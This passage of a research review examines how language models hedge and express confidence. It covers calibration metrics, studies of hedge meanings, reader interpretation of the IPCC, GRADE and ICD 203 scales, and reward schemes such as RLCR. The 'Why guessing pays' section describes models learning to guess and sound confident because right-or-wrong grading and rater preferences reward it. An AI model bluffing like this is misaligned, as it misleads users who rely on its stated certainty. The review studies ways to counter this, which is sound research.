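These are medians over the models that gave usable answers. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave unusable answers, because they either graded nearly every claim the same or ignored the instructions. A rank correlation near zero means a model's stated grade did not indicate which of two claims had the better evidence.

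Tayebi Arasteh's controls suggest that the classifiers trained on activations relied on the wording of the claims, so their results don't establish that the models know how strong the evidence is and fail to say so. A classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 78.9, higher than any classifier that used activations. Adding the activations to the words did not help for any of the 22 models. The smallest model also gave the best results and the reasoning models gave the worst, which would be odd if the signal came from an understanding of medical research.

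The signal also failed to carry over to new material. The grades came from three frameworks: one for preventive care, one for public health programmes, and one that rated individual trials. After training on two frameworks and testing on the third, the median AUROC was 52.0, about chance. On new medical topics the median was 58.0, but scores ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores arose when all the claims on a topic came from one source, so a classifier could succeed by recognising that source's style.

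The grades are another difficulty. About 96% of the graded claims (19,870) came from a database of randomized trials called Trialstreamer. Tayebi Arasteh used an automatic risk-of-bias score to sort these trials into three bands, with evidence graded moderate, low or very low. Each grade therefore reflects how rigorous one trial was compared with others in the database, but the claim states only what the trial found. A model asked about the evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure might answer "high" based on all the trials of the drug it has learned about, and would be marked wrong if this claim came from a poor trial. Chance-level answers in this test do not show that a model would fail to judge a study if it could read the methods.

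The gap in correct grades is also partly an artefact, because the classifiers had learned how common each grade was from more than 14,000 labelled claims, while the models had seen at most eight. The grade was "low" for 48.5% of the test claims, so a program that always answered "low" would have beaten the median classifier. The rank correlations are a fairer comparison because they do not favour a system that has learned which grade is most common.

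Tayebi Arasteh tested whether the signal tracked evidence or just truth. In a set of claims where grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the activations that tracked grade predicted truth only 50.4% of the time, which suggests that the two are separate. But the set contained only high and low grades, which came almost entirely from different sources. The classifier told them apart nearly perfectly, probably by recognising the sources, so the test is little help in showing whether the signal tracks evidence. Pushing a model's activations along the grade direction while it wrote changed its expressed certainty no more than pushing them in a random direction.

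The classifiers could still be used to flag claims with low or very low grades, with an AUROC of 69.2, but a program that reads only the text does about as well and needs no access to the model. Both would probably fail on claims graded under an unfamiliar framework. A developer who wants a chatbot to report evidence grades should have it look them up in a guideline or a review rather than rely on the model's own grade.

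The experiment did not include any frontier models. Outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models such as Claude or GPT, but they can ask those models for a grade, so the grading half of the experiment would be easy to repeat. A useful version would also show each model the trial's design and size.

### Two ways to score a hedge

Hedges can match how often a model is right, or how sure the model is. The usual measure of the first is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into groups by their stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

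ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.075.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. If a model is right on 60% of questions and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its ECE is 0, but a user can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE is also calculated from numerical probabilities, so an evaluator has to decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for.

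The second measure ignores whether the answer is right. Faithful confidence expression compares the model's words with the model's own uncertainty:

*F* = 1 − |*D* − *C*|

Here *D* is decisiveness, or how confident the words sound to people, and *C* is the model's internal confidence. Both run from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues formalised the idea in 2024 by comparing *D* and *C* for each assertion in an answer. A common way to estimate *C* is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree.

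The two measures can disagree completely. In the Sergeant Cuff example, the model named Charles Dickens as his creator in every sample, so its internal confidence was close to 1. "Charles Dickens created him" would be perfectly faithful but wrong. If a model's samples agree only half the time and it states one answer plainly, *F* is 1 − |1 − 0.5|, or 0.5, even if the answer is right. Saying "It might be" instead, with a decisiveness of around 0.5, would raise *F* to about 1.

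A simple average of *F* can hide a failure to hedge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without hedging, and its internal confidence is 0.95 on 90 of them and 0.3 on the other ten. The average is 0.885, although the model gave no warning about the ten doubtful answers. Yona and colleagues therefore averaged *F* separately at each level of confidence and weighted the levels equally, which in this example lowers the score to (0.95 + 0.3)/2, or about 0.63.

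Even with this correction, a score in the 0.7s is not enough to show that a model's hedges track its confidence. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every sentence it writes sounds half-sure, it scores 0.75. A narrower spread around the middle would give it a still higher score. It therefore helps to check whether decisiveness and confidence also rise and fall together.

### Do hedges have a stable meaning?

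Models might use hedging words consistently but with their own meanings. For instance, a model might say "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure, and a regular user could learn to read that correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

They calculated what each phrase meant for each model on each set. They first measured the model's confidence in every sentence by generating more answers to the same question:

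confidence in a sentence = 1 − (answers that contradict it ÷ answers generated)

A hedging phrase's value is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then "I think" has a value of 0.8. Sentences without a hedge form their own category.

The values were fairly stable within one set of questions, where a phrase's value differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one set of questions to another, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in history answers could therefore be badly misled by the same word in a science answer.

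Part of the change follows the difficulty of the questions. For most of the models, a phrase tended to have a higher value on question sets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" then means something like "probable for a question of this kind", which doesn't much help someone who doesn't know how hard the question is.

The phrases were also hard to tell apart by their values, though to a reader "almost certainly" and "possibly" mean very different things. Liu and Cohan measured how widely the values varied within a set of questions, as a fraction of their average. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the variation was 8%, so if its phrases had an average value of 0.8, most would lie within about 0.06 of that. The widest variation, for Llama 3.1 8B, was only 29%.

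With unhedged sentences included, the order of the phrases was more consistent. If one phrase signalled more confidence than another on one set of questions, it usually did so on others, and the rank correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it did not fall for the small Qwen3 1.7B.

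For many models, then, users can learn more from whether the model hedges than from which hedge it uses. This partly supports OpenAI's 2025 rules, which put "I think" and "It might be" in a single tier, because a finer scale of phrases would imply distinctions that the models do not reliably make.

Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, and at most once per sentence, so the models may hedge differently in ordinary conversation. Their confidence measure also counts a model as certain when it makes the same mistake every time, so hedging that answer would count against the model even though it would help the user.

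### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might give them a better sense of what they don't know. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning steps of seven models on mathematics, science, law and logic puzzles. A language model rated how decisive each step sounded, and its ratings of short texts agreed closely with people's.

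The researchers measured internal confidence in three ways. The first used the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The second combined those probabilities with the model's activations, so that doubt in an early step carried over to later ones. For the third, they stopped the model before a step, had it continue from there ten times, and counted how often it wrote something consistent with the original step.

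The results for two of the models show that faithfulness and accuracy can differ widely. The easier questions come from LegalBench, a set of legal problems, and the harder ones come from HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions.

| Model and questions | Correct answers | Decisiveness | Confidence from next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, legal | 76% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, expert | 6% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
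| QwQ-32B, legal | 82% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| QwQ-32B, expert | 11% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

DeepSeek-R1 8B sounded just as sure on questions it nearly always got wrong as on questions it usually got right. Its words still matched its internal confidence reasonably well, because that confidence did not fall either. QwQ-32B became less decisive on the hard questions, but not nearly enough. Better hedging alone would not have protected users of either model, because the models themselves were wrongly confident. These figures differ from ordinary calibration scores because decisiveness is averaged over all the steps, and many steps can be correct even when the final answer is wrong.

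These two models scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on the corrected score, depending on the questions and the measure of confidence. Gani and colleagues call this moderate. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence from next-word probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from repeated sampling. The higher figure may partly reflect the wording itself, since next-word probabilities also depend on how predictable a phrase is. How well a model's words track its uncertainty thus depends heavily on how uncertainty is measured. Results from studies that use only one measure, including Liu and Cohan's, may not hold for another.

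Training on reasoning made two models' answers sound more hesitant without lowering the models' measured confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of mathematical and scientific reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, measured from its activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5 7B changed in the same direction.

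The new hesitation consisted of self-questioning and corrections. A phrase such as "Wait, let me check" may be a step in solving a problem rather than a report of doubt, just as a careful accountant rechecks a sum that is almost certainly right. In that case the low score is less worrying, as long as the final answer is worded properly. But some users read the reasoning to decide how far to trust the answer, and they could easily mistake a routine check for uncertainty.

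Gani and colleagues also prompted models to express their confidence faithfully, and in one prompt told them that they have good insight into their own certainty. Earlier research had found that such prompts help ordinary models. In the reasoning models, they improved accuracy but barely changed faithfulness.

All of these reasoning models are well behind the current frontier, and newer models may do better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three older models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with their successors (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) as judges of whether summaries were faithful. The newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence. Asking for a confidence rating also tended to make the older models less accurate, but not the newer ones. This progress is limited, because the model writes both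 the verdict and the confidence rating, and the two can be consistent even when both are wrong.

### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these experiments used exam questions or research papers, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is closer to ordinary use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

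Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation associated with some of the more sensitive questions. The recurring errors often came from claiming too much. Several chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations, and others gave outdated figures or policies as current. Adding a few words, such as "in England" or "as of 2024", could have made these claims true. Someone checking their rights or benefits would need those words more than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes.

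Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies. When a chatbot answers the same question differently on different days and the facts haven't changed, repeated sampling would probably have shown low confidence, and the chatbot should have hedged. Someone who asks only once can't notice the inconsistency.

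## How do readers understand hedges and evidence grades?

A model can choose its hedges well and still mislead readers who interpret them differently. If it says "very likely" about claims that are right 95% of the time, and readers take the phrase to mean 80%, they will trust those claims less than they should. Doctors, climate scientists and intelligence analysts dealt with this problem long before chatbots existed, and each profession has an official vocabulary for reporting how well evidence supports a claim.

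### GRADE: one scale for medical evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) sorts evidence about a treatment into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. More than 120 organisations endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*

Reviewers rate the evidence for a specific claim, such as that a drug prevents deaths. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, describe a simplified version in which randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find serious problems of five types:

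- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- imprecision, when there is too little data to estimate the effect closely
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, when the studies covered different people or treatments from the ones in question
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared

They can also raise the rating of well-conducted observational studies that found a large effect, as *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains. Each level has its own wording:

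| Certainty | Recommended wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

The same evidence can receive different ratings depending on how strong the claim is. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. The whole interval is above zero, so if there are no other problems, reviewers can state plainly that the drugs reduce deaths. But if they count only a reduction of at least 10 deaths per 1,000 as important, the interval includes unimportant effects. The rating then drops to moderate, and reviewers should write that the drugs "likely" have an important benefit.

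In the sleep-medicine case, a single observational study would start with a low rating, so a reviewer would write that the medicine "may" increase falls. If the study didn't account for bad sleep, the reviewer could lower the rating to very low. For readers who know the scale, "may" has a defined meaning here, though it is vague in ordinary speech.

Few patients understand hedges and evidence grades. In *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions*, researchers asked people who produce and use medical reviews about hedged wording, and more than 60% found the statements for the top three evidence grades acceptable. This doesn't show that they understood the statements, because a reader could approve of "likely" while taking it to mean anything from 55% to 95%.

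### The IPCC's two scales

GRADE gives one rating, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules for these scales in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but there is no fixed formula. The guidance tells readers not to interpret confidence as a probability.

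Likelihood is a probability, and its seven terms run from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). If authors can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should describe the evidence and agreement without stating confidence or likelihood. If they know the direction but not the size, they can state their confidence. Once they can put a probability on an outcome, they should state its likelihood, and their confidence should then be high or very high. A reader who knows these rules can therefore infer from an unqualified "likely" that the evidence is good.

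The scales are separate because a probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Joyce makes this distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. For the same reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

The IPCC's likelihoods are less uniform than its scale suggests because, as Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, they are calculated with two kinds of statistics that interpret probability differently. Dethier reads the likelihood terms as expressing only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis.

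Authors may also state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, when the evidence is overwhelming. They should report low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and explain why they are including them.

### The US intelligence standard

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It also has seven likelihood terms, but with different ranges.

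| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | No standard meaning |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | Moderate-certainty evidence |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | No standard meaning |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | No standard meaning |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% probability "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". Language models learn from documents in both fields, so their training data includes careful experts using "likely" in incompatible ways.

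Under ICD 203, likelihood means how probable an event is, and confidence means how strong the basis for the judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Readers could easily take "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as a statement about how unlikely the attack is.

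This rule has not ended the confusion. In a paper written in 2019 and released five years later, the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) complained that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies set their own criteria. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. If nearly every judgment is rated moderate, the label barely helps readers tell stronger judgments from weaker ones.

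NIU also doubts that probability and confidence ratings can be fully separated. An analyst can plausibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that confidence in this judgment is moderate. But it makes no sense to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because an extreme probability needs good evidence. In general, the weaker the evidence, the less an analyst can justify moving away from the probability that seemed reasonable beforehand. The ratings are still worth separating near the middle of the scale, where the same probability can come from excellent evidence or almost none.

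### What people take "very likely" to mean

An official definition helps only if readers know it and use it. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's probability terms on 223 people at the University of Illinois. Participants read 13 sentences, most of them from the IPCC's 2007 report and some with altered wording. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the official table of definitions at any time. Two more groups read sentences with a numerical range after each term, the official range for one group and a narrower range for the other.

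| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

People read the strongest terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended. When the terms appeared without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The results for the negative terms may exaggerate the problem, though, because half of the sentences with those terms contained a double negative, such as "heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent", which may have confused some participants.

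Putting numbers in the sentences reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%, a modest gain given that the correct range was on the screen. The table alone helped less. When people could open it, only 13.5% of the ranges they gave for the four terms fell entirely within the official ones, compared with 6.1% for people without it. Explaining a chatbot's vocabulary on a help page would probably help no more than the table did.

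When a narrower numerical range followed "very likely", the range readers gave also narrowed, from 23 percentage points to 11. A writer can therefore use the width of a range to convey how good the evidence is, which a single word cannot do.

A later study had almost 11,000 participants, in 25 samples and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people everywhere read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. All participants had the official table, and half also saw the numbers in each sentence. The numbers raised the share of estimates that fell within the official range from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 38% to 48% for "likely". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, the share across all four terms rose from 27% to 40%.

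Another option is to change the definitions. Budescu and other researchers used Americans' everyday understanding of the four terms to set new boundaries between them. When they applied these boundaries to the answers from Britain and Australia, about 40% of the answers matched, compared with 26% for the official boundaries. This improvement is about as large as the one from adding numbers, and readers didn't have to learn anything. The IPCC can't easily redefine words it has used for decades, but an AI developer could choose each hedge according to what readers usually take it to mean.

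### Hedges in AI answers

Readers may react differently to hedges from a chatbot than to hedges in a climate report written by a committee. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some of the AI's answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), and others hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

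First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This does not prove that first-person hedges work better, because two effects can differ only slightly even when one is significant and the other is not. Developers still have a reason to test exact phrases before using them. Microsoft gives similar advice in its design guidance, warning that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

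In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can tell from a model's answer whether it is right. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

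The researchers compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how well the two match the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. When people saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the hedging and the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This matters for honesty because a model can sound better informed just by writing more. When the hedges matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

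Such hedges still don't warn readers about errors a model makes every time, such as attributing Sergeant Cuff to Dickens. The researchers also chose questions to cover a wide range of confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A model that is right far more often has fewer doubtful answers to flag.

Studies from 2026 extend these results but do not repeat either experiment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions after seeing an AI's advice. Their ratings were about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's stated certainty was high. Stated certainty had a larger effect than whether the advice was correct, and explaining the uncertainty made no difference to confidence.

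*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty. When the display marked uncertainty word by word, people agreed with the AI more often but didn't get better at detecting its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, as did separate ratings for each relationship stated in the answer. People who saw the relationship ratings also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently treating the AI's report of its own uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

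*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust in weakly supported answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust a precise percentage too much even if the model is well calibrated on average, although it did not test this on users.

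### Measuring how confident an answer sounds

To check a model's hedges against its accuracy, an evaluator needs to know how confident the hedges sound to people. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a dataset to measure this. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote hedged answers at five levels of confidence. Paid workers then rated how confident 10,000 of the answers sounded, from 0 to 100, with five workers rating each answer.

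Tao and colleagues identified workers who reliably followed the instructions, calculated those workers' average score for each level of confidence, and kept only scores within one standard deviation of that average. About a quarter of the 50,000 scores remained, and 1,622 of the 10,000 answers still had the required three scores. Some of the discarded scores were careless, such as a 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter also removed scores from people who sincerely read a hedge in an unusual way, so the dataset makes readers seem more alike than they are.

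A small program trained on some of the human scores predicted the rest with a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly. Tao and colleagues used the program to score models' answers on SimpleQA. GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.48, so the confidence its answers conveyed differed from their accuracy by 48 percentage points on average. Telling it to hedge when uncertain reduced the error to 0.34. The same instruction barely helped the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, whose error fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

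### When is there too much hedging?

People who want chatbots to be more direct have a reasonable case, because hedging has drawbacks, the simplest of which is lost information. Readers already take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the writer intended, so a model that adds the phrase to a well-established fact gives them a reason to doubt it. A person who hears that a vaccine is "very likely" safe may put off getting it.

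Hedges can also protect the speaker while making an answer less useful to the listener. ICD 203 tells analysts to make every judgment that would be useful and not to avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong. An evaluator can check for this kind of hedging in a model by comparing the accuracy of its hedged and plain answers. If both are right equally often, the hedges don't help readers decide which answers to trust.

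Selective hedging works better than hedging everything because it helps users choose which answers to check. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user has time to look up 25 of the answers in a reliable source. If the model hedges nothing or everything, the user has to pick the 25 at random. About five of them will be wrong, and correcting those brings the total to about 85 right answers. If the model instead hedges only 25 answers, of which 10 are right, the user can look up those 25, correct the 15 errors and end up with 95 right answers.

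The same hedges do harm if the user has no better source. If users replace the 25 hedged answers with their own guesses, which are right 30% of the time, the total falls from 80 to 77.5. This may explain why experiments have had conflicting results on whether uncertainty warnings improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

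Accuracy in such experiments understates the value of a warning, because participants usually have to answer immediately. Outside the experiment, someone who learns that the evidence about a sleep medicine is weak can ask a pharmacist before deciding. But this benefit disappears if people treat the hedge as a reason not to check, as some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did.

People may plausibly learn to ignore warnings, but these experiments can't show whether they do. Judging by their pay, participants in the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues spent about 40 minutes on it, too little time to become as used to hedges as someone who talks to a chatbot every day. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow users for weeks and vary how often the model hedges.

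So far, the harm from leaving out warranted hedges is better established than the harm from adding too many. People overestimated the accuracy of models' usual answers, and hedges that matched the models' confidence reduced this error. These results don't support hedging every answer. They also don't show at what probability a hedge starts to do more good than harm. That threshold depends on what the user can do with the warning and how serious a mistake would be.

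## Can training make assertions track support?

Developers refine a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a person or program gives each answer a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to hedge depends largely on which answers earn high rewards.

### Why guessing pays

Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, and found that nine of ten popular tests grade answers as either right or wrong. On the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a fair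 answer that contains invented facts. OpenAI ranks abstaining above a wrong answer, but a developer who trains a model to do well on right-or-wrong tests treats the two as equal.

A grader who checks only the date gives "It was probably 1912" the same mark as "It was 1912", so training with that grader doesn't reward the model for including "probably".

Chatbot developers also reward the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to favour confident ones, as DeVilling points out. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that reward models, the programs that predict raters' choices during training, inherit this preference. A hedge then loses points instead of just earning none. Raters may be right to mark down a needless hedge, but a rater who doesn't know the answer can't tell a needless hedge from a warranted one.

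### Stating the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring. The instructions for each question would state a confidence target *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

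*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence *p* is greater than the target *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 target, but its formula gives 3.) With a target of 0.75, a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so the model should abstain.

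Some national exams have penalized wrong answers for years, but Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in the question is new. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared in *Nature*, calls this an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, cautious models will do better on some tests and bold models on others, and developers can argue about which penalty is fair. Stating it lets one model do best whatever the penalty is, by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want to add stated penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, because few people pay attention to separate tests of hallucination.

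Until recently, it was unclear whether a single model could learn to follow a stated target. Wu and colleagues had trained a model on random targets, and it hallucinated about as often whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to a step in GRPO, a common training method. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know". With a target of 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1 after the subtraction and division. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, which also become −1 and +1, so the model gets the same correction whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9.

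Leaving out the division solves this problem but lets the largest penalties dominate training. The researchers therefore multiplied all the rewards for a given target by a factor that shrinks as the target rises, and phased this factor in. The factor scales gains and losses equally, so it doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile.

Raising the accuracy target from 0.1 to 0.9 made the resulting model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, abstain more often. Across eight tests, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The model can only give a plain answer or abstain, so this training doesn't teach it to hedge.

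### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model state how confident it is and to reward it for stating this accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, reflects on what could be wrong, and gives a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

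*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

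The accurate confidence does best. For any probability *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward peaks at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The peak expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

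Not every reward has this second property. If the reward contained only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Adding the point for correctness fixes this for the Brier penalty, but not for every penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer given with 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for the absurd answer.

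RLCR is closely related to the scheme with stated targets. If a model answers whenever its confidence *q* exceeds the target *t*, and its reward at each target is multiplied by 1 − *t*, then its average reward over all targets from 0 to 1 is *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. These are exactly half the RLCR rewards. Stating a confidence is therefore like committing in advance to answer at targets below that confidence and abstain at targets above it.

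### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They removed both key paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

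| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

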